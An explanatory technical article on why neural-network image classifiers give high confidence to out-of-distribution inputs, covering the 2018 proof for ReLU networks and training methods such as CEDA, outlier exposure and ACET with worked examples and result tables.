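# Training classifiers to give provably low confidence far from the training data

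## Confidence, unfamiliar inputs and what a guarantee can say

A neural-network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. One trained on photographs of cats, dogs and horses returns three probabilities for a new photograph, one per class, and users commonly read the largest as the classifier's confidence. Because the list is fixed, a photograph of a car also comes out as some mixture of cat, dog and horse. This design assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption. In practice, classifiers also receive other inputs and can give them misleadingly high confidence.

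The car photograph is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input for this classifier, meaning it belongs to none of the classes. In-distribution inputs are the kind the classifier learned to sort. Since 2018, researchers have tried to build classifiers whose confidence on OOD inputs provably stays low. Much of this work comes from the University of Tübingen.

Two older papers showed that classifiers can be highly confident on inputs unlike their training data. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved unrecognizable patterns that image classifiers labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. Retraining a digit classifier on such patterns did not stop new ones from fooling it. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that a classifier of handwritten digits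 gave random noise an average confidence of 91%.

Later networks have this problem too. *DCAC* (2026) describes a variant in CLIP, a model that compares images with text, where some OOD images look nothing like a class but match its text description closely enough to get a confident label.

### From scores to confidence

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. With K classes and logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x) on an input x, the probability of class k is

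p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / (exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))),

and the confidence is the largest of the p_k(x).

Suppose the logits for cat, dog and horse are 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the confidence is the largest of these, 93.6%. Logits of 104, 101 and 100 would give the same result, because only the differences between logits matter. Doubling the original logits to 8, 2 and 0 doubles those differences and raises the confidence to 99.7%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute much of the high confidence on OOD inputs to the exponential, because modest changes in the logits change the probabilities a lot, which makes a roughly even spread uncommon.

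The formula does not measure whether x resembles the training data. The logits respond to whatever features separate the classes, and an image can contain such a feature without containing the object. For example, one of the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved for the class "baseball" had red stitching on white but little else resembling a baseball.

If all three logits are equal, each class gets 1/3. The confidence cannot go lower, since three numbers that sum to one cannot all be below 1/3, and in general the floor is 1/K. It is also the sensible output for the car. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, reason that an OOD input typically has no relation to the task, so it offers no ground for preferring one class to another. They split the class probability into two parts:

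p(y|x) = p(y|x, in) · p(in|x) + (1/K) · p(out|x).

Here p(in|x) is the probability that x is in-distribution, and p(out|x) is 1 − p(in|x). Suppose a photograph has a 10% chance of showing one of the three animals and, if it does, a 93.6% chance of showing a cat. The overall probability of "cat" is 0.1 × 0.936 + 0.9 × 1/3, or about 39%. An ordinary softmax classifier in effect sets p(in|x) to 1 for every input.

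The lowest possible confidence is 1/K, where K is the number of classes. This is 10% for ten classes and 0.1% for a thousand, so a confidence of 40% is close to the minimum in the animal example but fairly high in a thousand-class task. A value near 1/K also doesn't show why confidence is low, since either a car or a dark, blurred photograph of a dog could produce it.

In most of this work, low confidence is a signal to stop relying on the classifier, so that ambiguity does little harm. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, mention a car that turns to its other sensors and a diagnosis system that asks a human doctor to check. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, add the option of moving the whole system into a safe state.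 *Deep Learning-Based Meat Freshness Detection with Segmentation and OOD-Aware Classification* (2026) gives a modest working example, in which a classifier with four freshness classes can reject inputs based on its confidence, with 0.5 as the reference threshold. Such a rule helps only if confidence drops on the inputs it is meant to catch, and it would not reject an image of a car that the classifier labels "dog" with 98% confidence.

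### Near and far

OOD inputs vary considerably in difficulty. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark, sorts them into near and far groups. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, the near group contains photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far group contains digits, surface textures and scenery. The benchmark's earlier version, *OpenOOD* (2022), defines near sets as those that differ from the training task only in meaning, and far sets as those that also have an obviously different visual style.

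A change of style alone does not make an input OOD. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog. Glare and reflections on the packaging film do not make a picture OOD for the meat inspectors' classifier either, because the picture still shows meat of one of the four grades.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover such a wide range of objects that it is hard to separate near test sets from far ones by meaning. Zhang and colleagues instead group the test sets by how well existing detectors perform on them. "Near" then partly means "hard", so detectors unsurprisingly do worse on the near sets. These sets remain hard, however. In *Representation Trajectories Matters*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) added evidence from a network's intermediate layers to a strong detector. This improved every comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100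 (a similar set with 100 classes), but the gains disappeared on the hardest near sets for ImageNet.

"Far" also has a mathematical sense, based on numerical distance rather than content. In a proof, an image is a point with one coordinate per pixel value, and it is "far from the data" if its distance from every training point is large. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the distance between any two images has a fixed upper limit. That limit applies even to a photograph of gravel given to an animal classifier, which is far OOD by content.

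### Two neighbouring problems

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy on familiar inputs. Of the test photographs it labels with 80% confidence, for example, about 80% should have the right label. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that modern networks are often poorly calibrated. A simple remedy called temperature scaling often works well. It divides all logits by a single number, fitted on held-out data from the training task. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this doesn't change accuracy.

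Temperature scaling does not fix overconfidence on OOD inputs. With a temperature of 2, the logits 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 93.6% to about 74%. If an OOD input produces logits of 40, 10 and 0, they become 20, 5 and 0, and the confidence still exceeds 99.9999%. A larger temperature would lower this confidence, but it would also lower the confidence on real cats. A more basic problem is that calibration averages over familiar inputs only, so a classifier could be perfectly calibrated on animals and fully confident on every car. Hein and colleagues therefore do not treat good calibration models as a substitute for OOD detection.

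Ordinary adversarial robustness is about small changes to familiar inputs. These changes are usually limited to an ℓ∞-ball of radius ε, the set of inputs in which no pixel value differs from the original's by more than ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.01 allows each to change by about two and a half of the usual 256 brightness levels, which is hardly visible. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, define a classifier as robust at an input x with true label y if it assigns y to every x′ in the ball around x.

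An OOD input has no true label to preserve, so the useful condition is that the confidence stays below some limit c at every x′ in the ball, whichever class is predicted. Label stability neither implies this condition nor follows from it. A classifier that labels a noise image "cat" with 99% confidence throughout the ball has a stable label but fails the OOD condition. If the label instead changes between cat, dog and horse, with 34% confidence each time, the condition holds and the instability does no harm. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, deliberately leave robustness on familiar inputs aside because it is known to reduce accuracy.

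### Three ways to score a detector

Researchers usually test out-of-distribution (OOD) detection by comparing a classifier's confidence on in-distribution and OOD inputs. The standard score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random in-distribution input gets higher confidence than a random OOD input. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

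Suppose a classifier assigns confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 to two animal photographs, and 0.85 and 0.3 to two OOD images. Pairing each photograph with each OOD image gives four pairs. The photograph has the higher confidence in every pair except 0.8 and 0.85, so the AUC is 75%.

Now suppose an attacker alters each OOD image within its ball to raise the confidence. The attack fails to raise A's confidence but raises B's from 0.3 to 0.95. Only one of the four pairs, 0.9 against 0.85, is still in the right order, so the adversarial AUC is 25%.

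An attack may miss the highest confidence in the ball. The guaranteed AUC therefore replaces each OOD confidence with a proved upper bound on the confidence anywhere in the ball. Such a bound over a whole region is called a certificate. Without a usable proof, the only safe bound is 1. No in-distribution confidence can exceed that, so the guaranteed AUC is 0%.

| Score | Value used for A | Value used for B | Pairs in the right order | Result |
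|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.3 | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Adversarial AUC | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Guaranteed AUC | 1 | 1 | 0 of 4 | 0% |

The true worst case for the tested images lies between the guaranteed and the adversarial figure, which can be far apart. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier against CIFAR-100 images with ε = 0.01 and got an AUC of 84.3%, an adversarial AUC of 13.0% and a guaranteed AUC of 0. They also tested a house-number classifier that they had trained against attacks. On the same OOD images and at a larger radius, its adversarial AUC was 99.4%, but its guaranteed AUC was also 0.

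That last zero could come from the proof method rather than from a weak classifier. A sound method never certifies something false, but Kwiatkowska and Zhang point out that the methods which scale best are incomplete, so they may fail to prove a property that does hold. High adversarial scores can also mislead. Attacks usually follow the direction in which confidence rises fastest, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a network's confidence can be exactly flat around OOD images. The attack then has no direction to follow, which can easily make a fragile detector look robust.

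All three scores depend only on the order of the confidences, so a classifier can do well on them while being badly overconfident. The digit classifier that gave noise an average confidence of 91% had an AUC of 90% on that noise, because it was usually even more confident on real digits. An operator who rejected only inputs with confidence below 0.5 would still have accepted most of the noise.

### Three things a guarantee can assert

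Some proofs show that a classifier's confidence tends to 1/K as an input is scaled up without limit. This rules out a known defect of ReLU networks, the most common kind, whose confidence tends to 1 in almost every direction. Other proofs also give a finite distance beyond which the confidence must lie within a chosen margin of 1/K. Because pixel values are bounded, real images cannot be scaled up without limit, so a classifier could satisfy the limit statement alone and still be certain about every car photograph.

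A bound over a ball applies to one input and everything within ε of it. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a chimpanzee, which is OOD for CIFAR-10. They prove that one of their classifiers assigns a confidence of at most 22.7% to every image within 0.01 of that photograph, where the lowest possible confidence is 10%. The bound holds against every possible attack that stays inside the ball. A second photograph of the same chimpanzee would almost certainly lie outside the ball and need its own certificate. A guaranteed AUC is computed from many such bounds, one for each OOD image in a test set.

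A statistical guarantee limits how often a detector errs over a population of inputs. For example, *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses a sample of familiar data to set a detector's threshold so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it wrongly flags at most a share α of familiar inputs. This guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector could meet it and still miss most unfamiliar inputs.

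## The 2018 proof that ReLU networks become certain far from their data

In December 2018, Hein and colleagues proved that moving an input far enough from the data, in almost any direction, makes a ReLU network almost certain of some class. The paper appeared in 2019 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. The proof relies only on the shape of the functions that ReLU networks compute and one mild condition on the weights, so it holds regardless of the data or the training method.

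### A function made of flat pieces

Each layer of a ReLU network takes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants, which is an affine operation (linear plus a constant). Each hidden unit then applies max(0, s) to its sum s, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. This step is also affine as long as no hidden unit's sum changes sign. The whole network is then affine too, because a chain of affine steps is affine.

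With two hidden layers, for example, the logits are

f(x) = W₃Σ₂(W₂Σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Here W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the weight matrices and b₁, b₂ and b₃ the constants. Σ₁ and Σ₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Multiplying out gives f(x) = Vx + a, where V = W₃Σ₂W₂Σ₁W₁ and a is the sum of the terms that don't contain x. Row v_k of V contains the slopes of class k's logit, one for each input coordinate.

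V and a change only when some unit switches on or off. For a given on-off pattern, each hidden unit imposes one linear inequality on x, so the inputs that share the pattern form an intersection of half-spaces. This is a convex polytope, a flat-sided region that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Some of these polytopes extend to infinity. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so finitely many polytopes cover the input space. Hein and colleagues note that the same description fits networks with convolutions, residual connections, average or max pooling, and leaky ReLU units (which shrink negative sums instead of zeroing them).

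A very small example network has one input x, one hidden unit h = max(0, x), and two classes with logits f₁ = 0.5h and f₂ = 0. Its input space is a line, split into two pieces at zero. To the right the logits are 0.5x and 0, and to the left both are 0.

### Why the confidence tends to 1

For any nonzero input x, the points tx move along a ray from the origin as t grows, and their distance from every training point eventually increases without limit. The theorem relies on the lemma that, from some t₀ on, all these points lie in the same polytope.

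This follows from convexity. A convex polytope contains the segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a polytope cannot return to it. Each polytope therefore contains at most one unbroken stretch of the ray. Since there are finitely many polytopes, there are finitely many stretches, and the last one extends to infinity.

Beyond t₀, V and a are fixed, and each logit is a straight line in t:

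f_k(tx) = t⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k,

where ⟨v_k, x⟩ is the inner product of the row and the input. Let m be the class with the largest ⟨v_k, x⟩. Its logit may start out behind, but it has the steepest slope and eventually leads all the others by a growing margin. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(f_m) gives

p_m(tx) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠m} exp(−t⟨v_m − v_k, x⟩ + a_k − a_m)).

Every ⟨v_m − v_k, x⟩ in this sum is positive, so every exponential shrinks to 0 and p_m tends to 1. So for any ε > 0, a large enough scaling factor brings the confidence to at least 1 − ε.

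The argument fails if two classes tie for the largest ⟨v_k, x⟩. When their rows differ, they tie only if x lies on the hyperplane ⟨v_k − v_l, x⟩ = 0. There are finitely many such hyperplanes and they have no volume, so a random direction avoids them with probability 1, which is what "almost every direction" means in the theorem. When two rows are identical, the two classes tie for every x, so the theorem assumes that V has no two identical rows in any polytope.

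The one-unit network shows both cases. To the right of zero, the logit difference is 0.5 times the distance from the origin, and the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5 × distance)). In the last column of the table, the logits are divided by a temperature of 10.

| Distance | Logit difference | Confidence | Confidence at temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
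| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 100 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.99995 |

To the left of zero, both rows of V are zero and therefore identical. The confidence stays at 50% however far the input moves.

Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network having identical rows, unless its output is constant anyway. For CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 pixel values, two rows would have to match exactly in all 3,072 coordinates, and nothing in ordinary training makes that likely. Identical rows are more likely to arise as in the example, where every unit in a layer is off and V is zero. In a wide network, hundreds of units would have to be off at once across a region that extends to infinity.

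A small network's output does occasionally level off in one direction. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained 15 networks with 4 to 128 hidden units to reproduce the curve x². The units were GELUs, which are smooth relatives of the ReLU, almost linear on one side and almost zero on the other. The outputs of 14 networks grew without bound in both directions. The other network had only positive input weights after training, so its output levelled off on the left.

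One such region would not exempt a classifier from the theorem, which would still apply along rays that end up in other regions. For the theorem not to apply at all, the network would need identical rows in every polytope that extends to infinity, and Hein and colleagues consider it completely open how training could enforce that.

### Why rescaling and rejecting do not help

Temperature scaling divides every slope along the ray by the temperature T. For any fixed T, the confidence still tends to 1, but it reaches a given level about T times farther out. In the table, a temperature of 10 moves the confidence of 0.99995 from distance 20 to distance 200.

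Rejecting low-confidence inputs has the same weakness, because confidence eventually exceeds any threshold below 1 along almost every ray. In the example, even with a threshold of 0.9999, the classifier accepts every input beyond a distance of 18.4 to the right.

One could instead add an output for "none of these" and train it on outliers. The proof still applies, because the new output only adds a row to V. Far from the data, the new class wins only in directions where its logit has the largest slope. Nothing guarantees that it will, as Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. They also trained a network on a two-class toy problem to give uniform confidence on outliers. Its confidence fell at first with distance from the data, but became high again further out.

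Replacing the softmax is not an obvious fix because, as Hein and colleagues note, it is the correct way to turn logits into class probabilities when a network trains on the usual cross-entropy loss. They conclude that preventing overconfidence arbitrarily far from the data requires changing the architecture.

### A classifier that does become unsure

The same paper contains a theorem about an older kind of classifier, the radial basis function (RBF) network. It computes each logit as a sum of bumps centred on the N training points x₁, …, x_N:

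f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²).

The coefficient α_kl is the height of the bump at training point l for class k, and γ controls how narrow the bumps are. Far from all the training points, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the softmax returns nearly 1/K for each class.

Hein and colleagues turned this into an explicit distance. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point. For each pair of classes, add up the differences between their coefficients, ignoring signs, and let α be the largest such sum. If

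r² ≥ (1/γ) log(α / log(1 + Kε)),

then every class probability lies within ε of 1/K. The logarithms are natural.

At x, each bump is no higher than its coefficient times exp(−γr²), so two logits differ by at most α exp(−γr²). The condition on r makes this at most log(1 + Kε). The probability p_k equals 1 / Σ_j exp(f_j − f_k). Each of the K terms in the sum lies between 1/(1 + Kε) and 1 + Kε, so p_k lies between 1/(K(1 + Kε)) and (1 + Kε)/K. The upper bound is exactly 1/K + ε, and the lower bound is at least 1/K − ε.

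With K = 10, ε = 0.01, α = 100 and γ = 1, log(1 + Kε) is about 0.0953, and the square root of log(100/0.0953) is about 2.64. Every class therefore gets a probability between 9% and 11% at any point at least 2.64 from the nearest training point. The coefficients hardly affect this distance, since raising α to 10,000 increases it only to 3.40. The width of the bumps matters much more, and lowering γ to 0.01 with α still at 100 increases the distance to 26.4.

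Anyone can check whether a given input is far enough away for this bound to apply, but inputs that resemble the training data can be that far away too. If a new photograph of a cat differs from its nearest training photograph by 0.05 in each of 3,072 pixel values, the two are 2.77 apart. With the numbers above, the network's confidence would be as low for this cat as for random noise. Wider bumps would avoid that, but they would also push the guaranteed region further away.

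The theorem showed only that low confidence far from the training data is possible for some classifier. Hein and colleagues called proving a similar result for a class of neural networks a very important open problem.

### How far is far?

The ReLU theorem requires an unbounded domain, and images lie in a bounded one, so Hein and colleagues state that it does not directly apply to them. They did use its construction to find scaled noise on which their networks were certain. Two CIFAR-10 images can be at most 55.4 apart. A logit difference that grows by 0.5 per unit of distance can become large within that range, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

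The theorem also gives no value for t₀ or the slopes. It applies both to the one-unit network, which has a slope of 0.5 and reaches 99.9% confidence at a distance of 13.8, and to the same network with a slope of 0.05, which would reach that confidence at 138.

Two papers give some idea of how soon the last affine piece begins. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of two-layer ReLU networks quickly become linear along rays outside the training range. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, saw the same in networks fitted to one-dimensional curves. Their plain ReLU networks typically continued the trend at the edge of the data, whereas networks with layer normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, soon levelled off. But these were regression networks with few inputs, so they are only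 indirect evidence about image classifiers.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports nearly the opposite of the theorem for deep networks on more realistic inputs. As inputs moved further from the training distribution, predictions often drifted towards a constant, roughly the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss on ten equally common classes, that guess is 10% for each class. The pattern held on eight datasets, for both convolutional networks and transformers.

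The two findings are compatible. A theorem about the limit allows confidence to fall before it rises, as it did in the toy example by Rashid and colleagues. Rocha and colleagues add that normalization layers can keep a network's internal values bounded, and that in high dimensions a network's output on a distant input may depend on little more than its constant terms. But the drift is only a tendency, and the digit classifier that was highly confident on random noise did not follow it, at least not far enough to be useful. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to what a network will do on a particular photograph, but it rules out any proof that an ordinary ReLU network is unsure everywhere far from its data.

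### One extreme feature, and other measures of uncertainty

Many classifiers take tables of measurements instead of images, and a measurement may have no upper limit. A single measurement can also be far off while the rest look ordinary, for instance because someone entered it in the wrong unit. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) had medical data in mind, and in *Know Your Limits* they therefore studied what happens when one feature grows and the others stay fixed.

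By the same convexity argument, the input eventually stays in a single polytope. Each class's slope is now its entry in one column of V. If V has no zero entries and that column has no repeated values, the confidence again tends to 1. One sufficiently extreme feature value is then enough to make the classifier almost certain, even if the other features are ordinary.

Time is a feature of this kind. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) predict from a brain scan and a time point whether a person is cognitively normal, mildly impaired or has Alzheimer's disease. They trained on data from 2005 to 2008 and also tested on data from 2016 onwards. They show theoretically that ReLU classifiers become overconfident in such long-term predictions, even when the classifier uses the person's earlier scans and scores.

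Ulmer and Cinà then asked whether other measures of uncertainty do better than the confidence of a single network. A common approach is to combine several networks, in the hope that they will disagree on unfamiliar inputs. An ensemble consists of networks that someone trained separately, while Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with different random units switched off. Either way, the result is several sets of class probabilities and their average. The paper considers four scores:

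- the largest class probability
- the class variance, which is how much the networks' probabilities for a class vary, averaged over the classes
- the entropy of the average, which is zero if one class has all the probability and highest if all classes are equally likely
- the mutual information, which is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the individual networks, so that it is high when each network is sure but they contradict one another.

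Their main theorem is that all four scores settle to fixed values as the feature grows, provided that each network's V has no zero entries in its final polytope. This is because each network's logits eventually become straight lines, so its class probabilities approach a limit. The scores are continuous functions of those probabilities, so they approach limits too.

An ensemble's uncertainty can approach a fixed value without the ensemble becoming confident. Suppose five networks each become certain in the limit. If all five predict "dog", the average confidence is 1 and the other three scores are 0, so the ensemble is as overconfident as a single network. If three predict "dog" and two predict "cat", the average confidence is 0.6, and the entropy and the mutual information are both about 0.67, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69. A detector could easily flag this input. The theorem rules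 out uncertainty that keeps growing with distance, a weaker result than the paper's subtitle, "Uncertainty Estimation with ReLU Classifiers Fails at Reliable OOD Detection", suggests. Whether detection fails depends on how often the networks agree, and Ulmer and Cinà leave that relationship to future work.

Their experiments fit this reading. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, a single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large open-ended regions of constant uncertainty. An "anchored" ensemble, whose training encourages the networks to differ, had far fewer, and it showed almost no false certainty away from the data when mutual information was the score. The assumption about zero entries held for most of the plane. In one plot of a single network, about 6.3% of the points violated it, all in one corner. The proof does not cover GELU networks, a case Ulmer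 and Cinà left open, but Rocha and colleagues later measured growth in both directions, which suggests that GELU networks behave in much the same way.

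## Training for low confidence on noise and outliers, 2018 to 2019

Pixel values are bounded, so a ReLU network could in principle have low confidence on every image outside its task, regardless of its confidence on inputs beyond those bounds. Hein and colleagues therefore looked for a way to train networks towards this. They also considered using a second model to estimate how likely an input is under the training data, but thought this less promising because others had found that such density models can rate unfamiliar inputs as very likely. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) found the same problem in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. Their density model for CIFAR-10 usually rated photographs of house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 photographs, with an AUC of 15.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

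### Penalizing confidence on noise

The simpler of the two training methods that Hein and colleagues proposed is confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). It adds noise images to the training data and penalizes the classifier for being confident on them. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

(1/N) Σᵢ −log p_yᵢ(xᵢ) + λ E[max_k log p_k(Z)].

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on N training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, which is small when the classifier gives the correct classes high probability. In the second term, Z is a random noise image, E is the average over such images, and max_k log p_k(Z) is the logarithm of the classifier's confidence on Z. With ten classes, this logarithm is 0 at full confidence and −2.30 when every class gets 10%. The weight λ was 1, and half the images in each training step were noise.

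The two terms conflict only if some of the noise looks like training images. That practically never happens, since randomly drawn pixels do not form a handwritten digit.

Half of the noise images were training images with shuffled pixels, and the other half had uniformly random pixel values. Hein and colleagues blurred each image using a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation between 1 and 2.5, which turns fine speckle into larger blotches. Because blurring reduces contrast, they then rescaled the pixel values to span 0 to 1 again. Generating this noise requires no knowledge of which OOD inputs the classifier will meet later.

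### Real images instead of noise

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues published at about the same time, has the same two-part structure. It uses real images as training outliers, the examples on which the classifier should be unsure. Its penalty on an outlier z is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution,

−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(z).

This equals the classifier's average loss on z if z's class label were chosen at random. Like CEDA's penalty, it is smallest when the classifier gives every class probability 1/K.

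The two penalties differ most when the classifier is badly overconfident. Suppose a three-class classifier assigns an outlier the logits 40, 10 and 0. Lowering the top logit to 39 hardly changes the confidence, so CEDA's penalty stays at almost 0, while the outlier-exposure penalty falls from 23.3 to 22.7. Training follows the gradient of the penalty, so outlier exposure strongly corrects the classifier on this outlier and CEDA barely does. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe the difference as typically minor in practice, though.

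The choice of outliers matters more. For their CIFAR classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs from the web, after removing images that appear in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. After ordinary training, they fine-tuned the classifiers for ten passes with λ = 0.5. The CIFAR-10 classifier's average AUC over a range of OOD test sets rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. Its AUC against CIFAR-100 images, which are near OOD, rose from 87.9% to 93.3%. Its test error rose from 5.16% to 5.27%, while a network trained with outliers from the start had an error of 4.26%.

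Some OOD inputs similar to the training data remained hard to detect. A CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10 images improved only from 75.4% to 75.7%, and a classifier of 365 kinds of scene improved only from 61.5% to 63.1% when tested on 69 other kinds.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried making outliers by adding noise to training images. The network quickly memorized the noise pattern and detected new kinds of OOD input no better than before. Using images from a generative network as outliers worked a little better, increasing the average AUC of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 88.1% to 89.6%. Further training on real outliers raised it to 97.2%.

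The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. When the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier came from ten CIFAR-100 classes, the average area under the precision-recall curve (a score that accounts for how rare OOD inputs are) was 78.5%. It rose to 85.1% with 30 classes, and further classes added almost nothing. A sample of 50,000 tiny images worked nearly as well as the much larger set, and Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich provide a cleaned subset of 300,000 as a substitute on their code page, *outlier exposure*.

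The same paper also tested classifiers with an added "none of these" output. Even with outlier exposure, they were worse at detecting OOD inputs than a classifier that spreads its probability over the ordinary classes.

### Searching around each noise image

CEDA and outlier exposure lower a network's confidence on the outliers themselves, but a network can meet both objectives and still be highly confident on images very close to those outliers, because an image has so many pixel values.

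Suppose a CIFAR-10 network gives all ten classes equal logits on some noise image. Suppose also that, near this image, increasing any pixel value changes one class's logit lead over each of the others at a rate of 0.01 per unit, raising the lead for some values and lowering it for others. If all 3,072 values change randomly by up to 0.3, most of the effects cancel, so the lead typically changes by about 0.1 and the confidence stays near 11%. If each value instead moves by 0.3 in the direction that increases the lead, the lead grows to 0.3 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 9.2, and the confidence reaches 99.9%.

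Adding more random noise to the training data would almost never produce this second image, so *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) calls random sampling statistically inefficient for this purpose.

The second method from Hein and colleagues, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), looks for such images during training. Its loss is

(1/N) Σᵢ −log p_yᵢ(xᵢ) + λ E[max_{‖u−Z‖∞ ≤ ε} max_k log p_k(u)].

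The only change from CEDA is the extra maximum over u, which ranges over the ℓ∞-ball of radius ε around the noise image Z. No formula gives this maximum for a deep network, so ACET approximates it by projected gradient descent, a standard attack method. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a noise image.
2. Compute for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the confidence, and move it by 0.0075 in that direction.
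3. If a value is now more than 0.3 from where it started, move it back to that limit.
4. Repeat the two previous steps until there have been 40 moves, and keep the worst image found.
5. Adjust the network's weights to lower the confidence on that image, while also reducing the usual loss on the training images.

The search is the inner maximization, and the weight adjustment is the outer minimization. Forty moves of 0.0075 add up to 0.3, so a pixel value can just reach the edge of the ball. Half of each batch is noise, so 40 extra passes over that half make a training step take roughly 20 times as long as with CEDA.

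*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) describes ACET as adversarial training on the outliers. Ordinary adversarial training runs the same kind of search around familiar images to keep their labels correct.

A radius of 0.3 allows each value to change by about 77 of the usual 256 brightness levels, which would be very visible in a photograph. A radius this large does little harm around noise, because the modified images still don't resemble any training image. If a ball did contain a picture of a cat, ACET would train the classifier to give low confidence on a cat.

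### Results on images, noise and attacked noise

Hein and colleagues tested the methods on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each dataset they trained one classifier in the ordinary way, one with CEDA and one with ACET. All three were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that reduces overconfidence by itself, so the ordinary classifier was a fairly strong baseline. They did not train any classifier on the OOD image sets used for testing, or change the settings for each set.

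The attack on noise at test time had the same radius of 0.3 as in training but took 200 steps instead of 40. These are the mean confidences of the CIFAR-10 classifiers:

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
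| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Attacked noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

CEDA lowered the confidence on noise to the minimum of 10%, but the attack raised it to nearly 100%. The AUC on attacked noise was 3.2% for CEDA and 99.9% for ACET. ACET was therefore robust even to an attack with five times as many steps as the one used in training.

Both methods also reduced confidence on house numbers, which neither had trained on. They made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 images, which show unfamiliar animals and objects. With a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, the ordinary classifier also accepts 71.5% of CIFAR-100 images, and the ACET classifier accepts 71.1%.

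Hein and colleagues attribute this to the similar structure of the images. The classroom result fits that explanation, since a photograph of a classroom has edges and textures that the blurred noise lacks. Classrooms have little to do with the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so training on noise also failed on some far OOD inputs.

Results on other datasets were similar. For the house-number classifiers, whose training images look quite different from photographs of rooms, ACET cut mean confidence on classrooms from 72.2% to 14.8%. For the digit classifiers, it cut mean confidence on pictures of clothing from 65.4% to 23.9%, but on handwritten letters only from 82.1% to 75.2%. Some letters look exactly like digits, so even an ideal classifier would remain confident on a few of them.

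The cost in accuracy was small:

| Training data | Test error: ordinary / CEDA / ACET | Mean confidence on attacked noise: ordinary / CEDA / ACET |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51% / 0.74% / 0.66% | 100.0% / 10.2% / 16.2% |
| SVHN | 3.53% / 3.50% / 3.52% | 100.0% / 94.6% / 10.1% |
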